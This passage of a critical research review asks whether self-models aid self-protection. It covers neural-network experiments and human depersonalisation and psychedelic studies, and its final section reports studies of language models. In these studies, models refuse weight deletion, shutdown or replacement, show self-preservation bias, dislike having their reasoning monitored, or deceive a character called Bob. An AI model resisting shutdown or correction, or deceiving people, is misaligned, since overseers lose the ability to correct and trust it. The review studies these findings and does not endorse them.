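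It is also unclear whether the square represented the agent's attention or the ball. The ball was in the window on 97 per cent of steps, so a square that followed the ball would also carry plenty of information about the window. If the square stayed with the window on the steps when the ball was outside the window, the case for calling the square a model of attention would be much stronger.

Agents depended on the square in moderate noise, but much less when every pixel outside the window was black. The window then stood out as a clear patch, so the agent could see where it was attending, and randomising the square made little difference to performance. The square still carried information about the window, so the agent had learned a representation of its own attention that it barely used in that environment. Decoding a self-representation from a network therefore doesn't show whether the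 network needs it.

### Attention schemas in groups

Other researchers have tested whether an attention schema helps agents to work together. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, trained teams to keep away from ghosts that wandered around a grid. The team lost a point for every ghost in view, so this task comes closer than most to self-protection. They compared five designs:

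- attention with no further module;
- a recurrent network, which has a memory, placed before attention;
- the same kind of network placed after attention;
- the same kind of network running alongside attention;
- a recurrent network that learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off.

The last design, the attention schema, scored best over ten training runs and again when teams had to clean a maze, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. The three middle designs are useful controls because they had the same kind of recurrent network but didn't use it to model attention. They didn't fully match the schema design in size, though, because it also had layers for switching attention off.

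Liu and colleagues also varied the design of the schema. In one version, the network still predicted its own attention but could not switch any of it off. In a second, the prediction went straight to the part that chose the actions. The second version and the full schema performed best. This fits the idea that a self-model helps when something in the system uses it, although the experiments were again exploratory.

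Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a version of the same design to test which networks benefit from a schema. They trained networks to sort pictures, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks, and recorded the patterns of attention that these "senders" produced. They then scrambled half of the recordings and trained a second network, the "receiver", to tell which ones were real, a task on which guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

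| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 81% | 71% |
| Sender without a schema | 55% | 53% |

An attention schema in the receiver helped somewhat, mainly when the sender had one too, but a schema in the sender helped much more. Modelling its own attention seems to have made a network easier for others to interpret.

The networks with a schema were larger, and Farrell and colleagues did not enlarge the others to match. Instead, they checked whether the larger networks were better in general, and found them no better at sorting pictures or at learning to sort a new set after the first. This makes a general benefit of size unlikely, but the networks also differed in wiring. The schema switched off some of the sender's attention completely, so the sender's recordings contained many zeros. Scrambling a pattern with many zeros may leave more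 obvious traces, whether or not the network that produced it can predict its own attention. A better control would be a sender that switched off parts of its attention without learning to predict it.

In a further test, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn they earned points for newly coloured pixels but lost most of them if both chose the same ones. The reward was

R = 0.5n / (1 + 1.7m),

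where n is the number of new pixels and m the number of overlaps. A hundred new pixels would earn 50 points with no overlap, but only about 18.5 with a single one. Pairs in which both networks had a schema averaged 2.04 points, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network *without* a schema gradually coloured more and more pixels, while its partner stayed cautious. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network with the schema had become predictable, which let its partner act more boldly.

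Being predictable helps a team, but it may be dangerous for an animal on its own. If a hare always swerves left, other hares can easily avoid it, but a fox can also catch it more easily. Farrell and colleagues accept that predictability is probably a disadvantage in competition. If the main effect of an attention schema is to make its owner predictable, whether it protects the owner depends on whether those observing it are cooperating or competing with it.

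### Becoming simpler by predicting oneself

*Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why a network that models itself would become easier to read. The network can get better at predicting itself either by improving its predictions or by becoming easier to predict.

They gave ordinary networks a second job. Besides recognising handwritten digits, say, a network had to output the activity of some of its own units. Training reduced the total

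L = w₁C + w₂S,

where C measures the network's errors on the digits, S is the average squared difference between its actual activity and its predictions of that activity, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each job. Training can lower S by changing the predictions or by changing the activity itself, since both depend on the network's connections.

Premakumar and colleagues tested self-prediction on digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, with ten training runs for each version. In all three tasks, the networks that predicted themselves became simpler. The values of their final connections clustered more tightly around zero, and estimates of how many parameters they effectively used were lower. Giving self-prediction more weight usually strengthened the effect, but with too much weight, the smallest networks failed to learn the digits at all.

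Accuracy fell slightly in most cases and rose slightly for the film reviews. Learning to predict themselves made the networks simpler, which is useful, but the self-predictions didn't control anything. They were extra outputs alongside the answer, and no part of the network used them as input. Premakumar and colleagues removed these outputs before measuring the networks' complexity. Removing them doesn't change the answers, so the self-predictions have an effect during training but none in a finished network.

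The networks' predictions of their own activity were also a minimal kind of self-model. In the digit networks, the layer that produced the predictions received its input from the same units whose activity it had to predict, so it could have done much of the task by copying. This is much simpler than a robot's prediction of where it will land if it jumps. The experiments also do not establish that the second task had to concern the network itself. They compared these networks with networks that had only one task, so some other extra task might simplify a network too.

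Even so, predicting themselves changed these networks. Removing the self-model only after training would miss that contribution, as it would for the robots that practised inside a self-model.

### An ablation that the wiring decided

In the December preprint *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) reports what looks like a very clean separation between acting well and knowing how well one is acting. An agent in a small grid world saw a faint cue, decided which of two kinds it was, and went to the matching place. On half the trials, it also had to state its confidence. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the agent was right and lost a point if it was wrong. Lower confidence counted as declining to bet.

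The agent stored what it had seen in a small shared memory. A self-model took in a summary of that memory, along with the agent's other internal activity and its preferences among the possible actions. The self-model compressed these inputs and passed the result to another component, which produced the confidence estimate. Phua trained this component to predict whether the agent's choice would be correct.

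Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros. Over 20 training runs, the agent chose correctly 88.5 per cent of the time with the self-model and 88.2 per cent without it, but its confidence no longer tracked whether it was correct. With the self-model, the agent was more confident on a correct trial than on an incorrect one in 92 per cent of comparisons. Without it, this fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Phua compares this with blindsight, in which people with brain damage can respond correctly to things they say they can't see.

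The wiring guaranteed that removing the self-model would stop the agent from being more confident when it was right. The part that produced the confidence had no other input, so once that input was always zero, confidence stayed at about 0.54 on every trial. Phua also let the part that chose the actions read the shared memory directly, so that removing the self-model would leave accuracy intact. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether tracking one's own success requires a self-model. A different agent might have kept this ability without one by drawing its confidence directly from the shared memory.

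The self-model learned something worth passing on, which the wiring did not guarantee. It reduced 89 numbers to about two independent quantities, and these predicted success better than a standard statistical summary of the same information.

One can also estimate what the confidence was worth. With its confidence stuck at 0.54, the agent bets nearly every time and earns about

0.882 − 0.118 = 0.764

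points per bet. An agent with the same skill that declined exactly those bets it was going to lose would earn 0.882. The intact agent declined only about 4 per cent of its bets in one of Phua's analyses, so the self-model can have saved it at most about 0.04 points a trial. That is a real but small contribution in this game. It would be larger for a robot that could refuse to cross a beam when it was unsure of its footing, where one wrong bet might be the last.

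In another experiment, which is more informative about control, Phua added random noise to the shared memory while the agents worked. Agents with the memory but no self-model dropped to 75 per cent accuracy when the noise was only about 4 per cent as strong as the signal. Agents with a self-model were still above 80 per cent when the noise was half as strong as the signal. They stayed robust even when the self-model was off and the action part read the noisy memory directly, so their robustness did not depend on the self-model filtering out the noise.

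Added size doesn't seem to explain the robustness either. In a pilot study with five runs, Phua replaced the self-model with a plain compressing layer of the same width, and these agents were as fragile as those with nothing in its place. But they had not had to learn to predict their own success, and learning this may have changed the rest of the self-model agents, much as self-prediction changed Premakumar's networks. Phua concludes only that the robustness comes from the training and design of the self-model agents as a whole.

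### Networks that test their own effects

A preprint by an independent researcher, Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, starts with a simpler system and asks when it comes to represent its own actions at all. A small recurrent network predicts four fluctuating signals, and its own action pushes one of them up or down. Two predictors work side by side. One receives a copy of the action and the other doesn't. Ye measures the value of the copy as

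(E₀ − E₁) / E₀,

where E₀ is the error of the predictor without the copy and E₁ the error of the predictor with it.

The network in effect experiments on itself. At each step it considers four possible actions and takes the one on which the two predictors disagree most. Bongard's robot likewise chose movements on which its candidate body plans disagreed. Over five training runs, the copy reduced the error by 84 per cent on average. When Ye replaced the copy with zeros while the action still affected the world, the informed predictor's error rose about seventeenfold. This part of the system clearly relied on the copy, which works like a corollary discharge.

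Ye also tried training the network's actions directly to make the copy as valuable as possible, but the network settled on a nearly constant action and the copy's value fell to about zero. If the network always raises a signal by the same amount, the uninformed predictor learns the raised level as a fact about the world, so information about the push gives no advantage. A system has to vary its actions to learn which changes it causes.

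Using one's action to make predictions turned out to differ from keeping a readable record of it. Ye tested whether a simple decoder could tell from the network's internal state that it had recently stopped acting. The decoder recognised only 12 per cent of such moments, even after training that pushed the network to record them. Ye then added one input, a running trace of the size of the action:

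τ(t) = 0.95τ(t − 1) + 0.05|a(t)|.

Here a is the action and t the time step. The trace fades slowly after the network stops, with about 8 per cent left after 50 steps. With this input, the decoder recognised 57 per cent of the moments.

Ye compares the trace to proprioception and describes the change as a breakthrough to explicit self-representation. A plainer reading is that the experimenter supplied the missing information and the decoder then found it. The decoder's success does not establish that the network uses the trace, which seems to have mattered little for prediction. In Ye's results, the copy of the action reduced the error by 80.7 per cent in a network with the trace and by 81.1 per cent in one without it. The informed predictor already had the current action as an input, so a fading record of past actions added little.

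Ye's boldest claim is that, once training stops, a system sustains a self-representation only if it is useful for prediction. In one experiment, Ye trained two networks to keep a record of whether they were currently acting. The first network's actions came from its own state and affected its next inputs. The control's actions were random noise with the same statistical pattern. By the end of training, the first network was 95 per cent accurate and the control 92 per cent. Ye then ran both for another 5,000 steps without training. The first network still scored 95 per cent, while the control fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing.

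The experiment doesn't show that idle self-representations tend to disappear by themselves, which would be an important result for the removal question. Ye froze all the connections in both networks before the last 5,000 steps, so neither network could learn or forget anything in that time. Whether a record was useful therefore couldn't have affected whether it lasted. The control's score must have fallen for another reason. For instance, the control may have scored well during training by constantly adjusting to the latest correct answers, which it could no longer do once its connections were fixed. The result also comes from a single training run.

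A better test would leave the connections free to change as the network continued to learn from its prediction errors alone. If the network's record of its own actions survived in many runs while the control's faded, it would probably have survived because it was useful. The experimenter could then falsify the record, so that the network represented itself as acting when it was still, and check whether its predictions went wrong in the way this mistake implies.

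## People whose sense of self weakens or disappears

Illness, drugs and meditation sometimes weaken a person's sense of being a single self. Researchers can't raise someone without a sense of self as an experiment, but they can study what people in these states are still able to do. If they protect themselves as well as before, the sense of self may not have been contributing to that protection. However, the evidence that the sense of self has disappeared comes mostly from people's later reports.

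### Depersonalisation

People with depersonalisation feel detached from their own thoughts and bodies, and often from their surroundings, which can look flat. Deane and colleagues quote the writer Gracie Lofthouse, who was 15 and sitting on a train when she suddenly felt as if she were in someone else's body. She still had her memories and feelings, but they seemed to belong to another person. Such states can last moments or years, and they often accompany depression, anxiety or trauma.

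Much self-representation survives in this condition. Lofthouse must still have known which memories were hers, or it would not have seemed strange that they felt like someone else's. The philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans similarly say in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans, “Self unbound”* that depersonalised people "know the experience is theirs while not experiencing it as theirs". They add that people with dementia can lose the ability to tell their own story while more basic layers of selfhood survive.

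Theorists disagree about what goes wrong first. Gerrans thinks the person doesn't have the emotional reactions her brain expects, and it explains their absence by inferring that she is no longer present in the experience. Deane and colleagues think she first loses her estimate of her own control. The violin student in their example could switch to an easier piece, but nothing a torture victim does stops the pain, so she loses confidence in each action, then in her ability to change course, and finally in her ability to control anything. Because she can't stop wanting the pain to end, the only way out is to shut down the process that produces the feeling. On their account, that process also produces the sense of being an agent, so she loses both.

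If this account is right, a person with little confidence in anything she might do should, like the goat after its bad landings, have almost no preference between a safe course and a dangerous one. If depersonalised people choose as decisively as anyone else, Deane and colleagues would have to explain how someone can lose confidence in her control overall but keep it for particular actions.

Deane and colleagues report no measurements of how depersonalised people respond to danger. One test would be to move a knife towards a depersonalised person's hand and record her skin conductance and how fast she pulls the hand away. If she pulled it away as fast as people who were equally depressed and anxious but not depersonalised, this defence would not depend on feeling that the hand was hers.

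Both theories predict dulled emotion, so a weak rise in skin conductance would not favour either. A better test would directly measure how much control people estimate they have. Suppose a light comes on after 75 per cent of a person's button presses, and 25 per cent of the time when she doesn't press. If Deane and colleagues are right, depersonalised people should underestimate how much difference their pressing makes.

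### Selfless states in meditation

Some experienced meditators also say that the self disappears, but they describe the change as peaceful or joyful. They report losing the sense of a lasting owner behind their thoughts and feelings. Deane and colleagues explain this with the same model and conclude that the change involves a *gain* in control.

They focus on a practice in which the meditator attends to something such as her breath, and brings her attention back whenever it wanders. Suppose her nose itches. Normally she would scratch, because she wants the itch to stop. If she watches the itch and does nothing, her wish to stop it gradually weakens. With practice she learns that she can adjust how much a goal matters to her, which the torture victim could not do. She also notices that itches and urges come and go without any effort on her part, and stops attributing them to a self. In Metzinger's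 terms, her self-model becomes less transparent, because she starts to recognise it as a model.

The meditator still finds pain unpleasant, but the unpleasantness no longer determines what she does. She also keeps at least one useful self-representation. She has to notice that her attention has wandered before she can bring it back to her breath, so something in her still tracks her attention.

Unlike a theory based only on missing emotion, this explains why one loss of self is distressing and the other is not. It also suggests why meditation can sometimes bring on depersonalisation. Someone who keeps attending to an overwhelming memory while practising inaction is in much the same position as a person who can't escape. But the theory would explain too much if researchers inferred a gain in control whenever a state was pleasant. They need a separate measure of control, such as the button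 and the light. If the theory is right, experienced meditators will not underestimate their influence on the light.

Deane and colleagues cite work on smokers as evidence that such practice improves behaviour. The smokers learn to watch a craving closely until it fades, which Deane and colleagues describe as highly effective in helping people to quit. Quitting is a form of self-protection, but a smoker can learn the exercise without losing her sense of self. The benefit therefore shows that the training can help people quit, but not whether selflessness contributes anything.

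### What people report losing on psychedelic drugs

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin can produce "ego dissolution". *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale* lists four losses under this term: self-reflective thought, the sense of being distinct from the world, the sense of having a body, and awareness of one's own life story.

Day and Zahavi (2026), in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, analysed 411 written accounts of taking the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, nearly all from one website. They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 of them, or 54 per cent. About 16 per cent of all the accounts described losing track of place or time, 9 per cent losing ownership or control of the body, and 2 per cent losing ownership or control of one's thoughts. Another 13 per cent described a stronger or larger sense of self. The accounts show that two people who both report ego dissolution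 may have lost quite different things. The figures can't show how common each effect is, because the writers chose what to mention and about a quarter had also taken other drugs.

Philosophers disagree about whether the loss is ever complete. Letheby and Raphaël Millière have argued that it can be, and both cite the journalist Michael Pollan, who wrote that 5-MeO-DMT destroyed his "I" while he remained conscious. Day and Zahavi reply that people seldom explain what they mean by "self" in these accounts, and that many say they can't describe or even remember what happened. They think the extreme cases involve a minimal self-consciousness in which one's identity seems unfamiliar and undefined. They also point out that the dispute is partly about terminology. Millière now accepts that every conscious experience has a first-person character, but prefers not to call this self-consciousness.

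Pollan wrote that his terror continued after his "I" had gone, which bears more directly on self-protection. Fear helps people protect themselves, so a protective response may have continued without a felt self. Alternatively, some part of his brain may still have represented him as being in danger. His account fits both possibilities, and it can't show how well he would have protected himself, because he wasn't trying to do anything at the time.

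### A self-model that binds information

Letheby and Gerrans (2017), in *Self unbound*, explain ego dissolution as a failure of binding, the process by which the brain combines separate features into one object. Someone who sees a green circle and a blue square has to combine each colour with the right shape, and when binding fails she may see a blue circle. Letheby and Gerrans think the brain similarly binds sensations, feelings and memories to a represented self. The self-model helps select and combine information according to how much it matters to the organism's goals. When a drug loosens this binding, things unrelated to what the person wants or needs can seem deeply significant.

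If they are right, we should expect that self-protection can fail even when a person's senses and body map are working well. She might see a boiling pan and the pattern on the kitchen tiles equally clearly, but find the tiles more important.

Letheby and Gerrans hold that the self-model represents a single, indivisible thing that lasts through time, and that no such thing exists. In the symposium, the philosopher Inês Hipólito asked how a self that doesn't exist could influence what the brain binds together. Letheby and Gerrans answered that representations of gods affect how people think whether or not gods exist, and that representations of the self work the same way. This is a good answer, and it means that someone can deny that selves exist and still hold that self-representation does functional work.

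John Michael, Hohwy's co-author, asked why the self-model should represent an indivisible thing rather than a loose bundle of experiences. People give priority to information about their friends as well as themselves, which suggests a gradual boundary between self and others. Letheby and Gerrans replied that a model of a table includes its shape, position and value, so a model of oneself can include one's relations to friends. Their reply makes the gradual boundary compatible with their view, but it gives no reason to prefer an indivisible self to a bundle.

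Millière's objection is more damaging because it concerns their evidence that the self-model has this function. They rely on work by the psychologists Jie Sui and Glyn Humphreys, who describe how people remember words about themselves better than other words, and recognise their own face faster than a friend's, even upside down. Millière pointed out that processing information *about* oneself quickly is different from binding experiences into a model of oneself as the one having them. Someone could do the first without it contributing to her sense of self.

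Letheby and Gerrans conjecture that the same mechanism sustains the sense of self and gives people an advantage in processing self-related information. They propose testing whether psychedelics shrink that advantage, as their conjecture predicts, and shrink it most in people who report the most ego dissolution. Millière doubted that any such experiment would be conclusive. These drugs impair attention and other abilities, so they might reduce the advantage simply by making people perform worse at everything.

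He has reason to worry. *Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics*, a review of experiments, covers 23 studies of attention under these drugs. Fifteen found impairments, and nine found no effect on at least one task. The review also covers 24 studies of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their actions. Of these, 16 found impairments, 12 found no effect on at least one task, and five found improvements.

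### Recognising one's own voice on psilocybin

*P300‐mediated modulations in self–other processing under psychedelic psilocybin are related to connectedness* (Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment close to the one Letheby and Gerrans proposed. Seventeen healthy people took psilocybin on one day and a placebo on another, at least two weeks apart. Starting 75 minutes after the dose, they said "ah" 280 times. Each time, they heard either their own voice or a recording of someone else's through earphones, and pressed a key to say that the voice was theirs, that it was another person's, or that they were unsure. On half the trials, the voice was two semitones lower than normal.

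Over all the trials, the share of correct answers fell from 80.4 per cent on placebo to 73.0 per cent on psilocybin. The results for voices at normal pitch, calculated from the published statistical model, are more informative:

| Voice played | Correct on placebo | Correct on psilocybin |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 92% | 86% |
| Someone else's | 83% | 81% |

Psilocybin reduced recognition of one's own voice more than recognition of another person's, as Letheby and Gerrans would expect. But participants on the drug were still right more often about their own voice than about a stranger's. The drug also had a much smaller effect than changing the pitch of the voice. By a similar calculation, lowering the pitch of a participant's own voice on the placebo day cut correct answers to about 62 per cent.

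Millière's worry still applies, although psilocybin did not affect accuracy equally for both voices. Suppose the drug only made people lose concentration and guess on one trial in ten, and six in ten of those guesses were "someone else". Accuracy would then fall to 87 per cent for their own voice and 81 per cent for other voices, which is almost exactly what happened. The published standard errors also match what you would get by treating every answer as independent, even though only 17 people gave them. A few strongly affected participants could therefore account for much of the difference.

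Smigielski and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. On placebo, the pattern about half a second after a voice began differed between the participant's own voice and someone else's. On psilocybin they found no significant difference, though they may have missed one in such a small sample. The change in participants' responses to their own voice was related to how strongly they reported feelings of unity. Participants still told the voices apart fairly well, so they probably didn't rely mainly on this brain response. Smigielski and colleagues cite a similar finding in meditators, whose brain responses to themselves and to others differed less the longer they had practised.

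### What preserved or impaired behaviour can show

The voice experiment shows why preserved behaviour is weak evidence that the felt self has no function. To press the right key, participants had to understand the question "Is this my voice?" and compare what they heard with what they knew about themselves, so they were still using self-representations even though their sense of self had changed. Letheby and Gerrans note that even people whose experiences no longer seem to belong to anyone usually know that they are having those experiences. Letheby and Gerrans also report that long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink, did as well as or better than matched non-users on tests of mental abilities. A brain region linked to self-reference was thinner in the users, and thinnest in those who scored highest for "self-transcendence". The tests show that people with an altered sense of self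 can still perform normally, but not that the users had stopped modelling themselves.

To test whether an unconscious self-model guides self-protection, an experimenter has to change that model while the feeling of ownership is absent. The rubber hand illusion offers a way to do this. Suppose a depersonalised woman watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand in time with her own hidden hand. She says that neither hand feels like hers, but she tries to pull away when a knife approaches the rubber one. If she stays calm when the strokes are out of time, her self-model must be guiding the defence without the feeling of ownership. If she instead stays calm whether or not the strokes are in time, the feeling may be necessary, or depersonalisation may have disrupted the self-model as well.

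Impaired behaviour is just as ambiguous, because a drug that weakens the sense of self also has other effects. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes one study in which LSD weakened the brain's response to unexpected sounds and another in which psilocybin weakened its response to unexpected touches, although three earlier studies found no such effect with sounds. A person who reacts slowly to a falling cup may have lost her sense of self, or she may have been slow to notice the cup. Higher doses don't solve the problem, since they are likely to increase both effects. A better test would be to give everyone the same dose and see whether those who report the most ego dissolution protect themselves worst, after allowing for how alert they are.

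Comparing different drugs would also help. *Looking for the Self* (Millière, 2017) reports questionnaire evidence that three classes of drug can dissolve the ego: classic psychedelics, dissociative anaesthetics, and drugs that activate the kappa opioid receptor. Each class acts on different receptors in the brain, so if people on all three showed the same failure to protect themselves, but only when they reported losing their sense of self, the side effects of any one drug would be a much less likely explanation.

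## Language models taught different answers to what "I" refers to

Researchers can change what a language model takes "I" to refer to, which is a more specific change than a drug makes in a person. The word might refer to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds), the process running on a computer, the family of models it belongs to, the goal it is working towards, or its preferences. If an operator ends the process and starts a new one with the same weights, a model that takes itself to be its weights has lost nothing, but one that takes itself to be the process has ended.

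Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, taught models these five answers and measured what each model then chose to keep. They took five models with public weights (gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma) and gave each one extra training separately on each of the five answers, producing 25 versions. Each training set had 1,200 questions and answers about what the model is and which changes it would survive. For example, the versions trained to treat their weights as "I" learned that anything with the same weights is the model itself, and that "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere", where the tensor is the set of weights. The training text contained no preferences, intentions, value judgements or claims about consciousness, and another model checked every answer for such content.

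A model could learn to recite such an answer without using it for anything else, like the unfaithful husband who sincerely calls himself faithful. The experiments test whether the answer also affects the model's choices.

### Which changes the models refused

In the main test, a maintainer proposes to end one of the five things, and the model approves or declines. One proposal would replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The new arrangement would do the job equally well, so the model has no task-related reason to object. Hao and Ho put each proposal to each version 64 times.

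They report that refusals of the change that would end the trained "I" rose by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. They describe these figures as increases over the original models, but the results for individual models in their appendix don't support this. The averages below come from those results.

| What the change would end | Original models refuse | Models taught that this is "I" refuse | Models taught another "I" refuse |
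|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the original models, refusals rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for process and 43 for family, stayed the same for goals, and fell by 6 points for preferences. The original models already refused nearly every change to their preferences, so training had little room to raise refusals there. The published figures are much closer to the gap between the last two columns than to these changes.

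The gap between the last two columns is more informative than a comparison with the original models. All 25 versions had the same amount and kind of training and differ mainly in what they learned that "I" refers to. The original models had none of this training, and the original gpt-oss reached a decision about its weights in only 9 of 64 answers. By this comparison, the models protected whatever they had learned to call "I" more than the other versions did on average. The evidence is weakest for goals, because models that had learned they were their preferences or their running process refused a new goal more often (76 and 85 per cent) than models that had learned they were their goal.

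In most versions, training changed what the models protected rather than making them more resistant to change in general. Hao and Ho found that refusals rose by an average of 18 points for changes to what a version had learned to call "I" and fell by an average of 14 for changes to other things. The fall occurred in 14 of the 20 combinations of a version and something it had not learned to call "I". The family versions, for example, refused to let their model series end about twice as often as the originals, but their refusals to have their weights deleted fell from 53 to 5 per cent. Only the models that took themselves to be the running process became more resistant in general, refusing four of the five changes more often than the originals did. They may have inferred that new weights or a new goal would require a restart, but this doesn't explain why they also objected to retiring the rest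 of their series.

A second test asked the models which three things to carry over to a new deployment. The weights versions put the exact weights first in 90 per cent of answers, compared with 5 per cent for the originals. The family versions kept an archive of earlier models in only 5 per cent of answers, which makes some sense because a family can continue without its archive. When the researchers reworded the option to cover the current model series, including its planned successors, the family versions kept it in 90 per cent of answers and the originals in 20 per cent. The new wording describes the family better, but it is also closer to the wording of the training text.

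### When an identical copy survives

Weights can exist on many machines at once, so deleting one copy doesn't necessarily end a model that considers itself to be its weights. Hao and Ho told each model about another deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the same individual as the model. They then proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work either to the other deployment or to an unrelated model.

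| What the models learned that "I" is | Say the copy is themselves | Accept replacement by the copy | Accept replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (original models) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The weights versions refused 71 per cent of the time when every copy of their weights would be deleted, but agreed 74 per cent of the time when a copy would remain elsewhere. This difference is the study's best evidence, because a model that had only learned to object whenever someone mentioned deleting weights would have objected in both cases. These models seem to have combined what they learned about "I" with the facts of the situation. The process versions mostly refused both replacements, as expected if "I"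 refers to the process, which either replacement would end.

This training comes fairly close to the test that Hommel's view requires, which is to change the contents of a self-representation without changing its mechanism. The result supports the claim that those contents can determine what a system protects, at least in its stated choices.

The results on making extra copies are less consistent. On average, the versions taught that their "I" could exist in several places approved an unnecessary copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of answers, compared with 15 per cent for the original models. But nearly all of the original models' approvals came from Gemma, which approved 69 per cent of the time before this training and 12 per cent or less afterwards. The other four models approved copies of themselves more often after the training, and usually approved copies of an unrelated system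 more often too.

### Protecting oneself or preserving things of a kind

The weights versions may have learned that deleting a model's weights ends an individual, and may refuse to end any individual. If so, they would object just as strongly to the deletion of another model's weights, and their refusals would not be self-protection.

Another scenario suggests that this worry is serious. The model configures its successor and can either let it keep the thing the model calls "I" or give it a different one. The family, goal and preference versions almost always let the successor keep it, which Hao and Ho interpret as the model continuing itself. They also asked three of the five models to configure the successor of an unrelated system. On average, the versions preserved the corresponding feature of that system in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 95 per cent when the successor was their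 own. Most of this preference therefore seems to be about what successors in general should inherit. The same control would be useful in the main test, where the weights versions could decide whether to delete an unrelated system's weights.

In another scenario, these three groups of versions trained the successor to see itself as their continuation in 43 to 48 per cent of answers, while the originals did so in 4 per cent. Hao and Ho say this goes against the operator's instruction, but the text they gave the models leaves the choice to them and doesn't specify which option the operator wants.

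### Where the resistance comes from

To resist a change because it would end you, you need to recognise it as your end and be disposed to avoid your end. The training supplied the first part by specifying when the model "ends", a word that people often associate with death and fear. The disposition to avoid an end may have come from earlier training. Martin and colleagues' theoretical agents show a similar separation: they make the same predictions about death but choose to live or die depending on their rewards. One could test how much the wording matters by teaching the models when the word "I" stops applying, without mentioning an end.

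There is evidence that many models already have such a disposition. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a slightly better system should replace the one in use. Each model made the decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. A model shows self-preservation bias if it recommends keeping the old system when it *is* the old system, but recommends switching when it is the new one. Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40 per cent of cases, and the rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Some of the bias may be models arguing for the role they were assigned. The bias weakened when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model, which fits the results on copies.

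*Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports a pattern in a model's internal activity that correlated with self-preservation. Adding the pattern made the model choose risky ways of surviving more often, and subtracting it made the model choose them less often. This intervention targets how much the model favours its own survival, not what it takes itself to be.

The two parts also separate in a simpler experiment from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025), which asked GPT-4o to write either "GPT" or a rival's name after each of a list of good and bad words. When developers access this model directly, it doesn't reliably identify which model it is. Without being told, it favoured GPT over Gemini in 53 per cent of its pairings, close to chance. Adding one line that identified it as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94 per cent, while a line that identified it as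 Gemini lowered it to 0.2 per cent. Even with no name assigned, the model paired words such as "me" with good words. It seems to have had a general preference for "me", and the name it was given determined which model that preference favoured.

Unlike the study of the five referents, this experiment includes a condition without the self-identification, and in that condition the preference for GPT's name disappeared. The names also affected ratings of a medical chatbot's safety on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o believed it was ChatGPT, it rated a chatbot based on GPT at 4.8 and one based on Gemini at 4.6. When it believed it was Gemini, the ratings were 4.6 and 5.1. Lehr and colleagues argue against role-play because an instruction to be neutral hardly reduced GPT-4o's bias in the word task. This is only partial evidence, since a model could play ChatGPT and still fail to be neutral. Favouring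 one's own name is also a much weaker behaviour than protecting oneself.

### Models that claim to be conscious

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua and colleagues trained models on text in which the model claims to be conscious, but left open what "I" refers to. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the models then expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having their reasoning monitored, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. The training text stated none of these preferences. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in the two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

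The study supports the view that a model's description of itself affects the preferences it expresses. It is weaker evidence about protection, because the models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks while expressing the new preferences. It also doesn't establish whether a self-representation produced those preferences. Characters in human writing who say they are conscious usually don't want to die, and a model could be imitating the whole character. The differences between the five referents are harder to explain as imitation, since few stories have a narrator who fears the loss of its weights but is happy to be replaced by a copy.

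### Weakening the difference between oneself and others

Other researchers have tried to make a model's self-representation matter less. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained three models to process statements about themselves and about someone else more similarly. In their test scenario, the model's goal is to steal a valuable object, and a burglar called Bob asks which room it is in. Sending Bob to the wrong room protects the model's chance of getting the object. The three models misled Bob in 74, 100 and 100 per cent of cases before training, and in 17, 9 and 3 per cent after it. Asking the models to be honest, without this training, made almost no difference.

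The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When they and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models always said correctly where Bob thought it was, and the third did so 95 per cent of the time. The training therefore left this distinction in place but weakened its influence on one kind of choice. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to give Bob the advice they would give themselves. The training matched a prompt about recommending a room to oneself with one about recommending a room to Bob, and nobody has a reason to send themselves to the wrong room. In a different story, about a treasure hunt, the smallest model still deceived Bob almost every time, although the two larger ones stopped completely.

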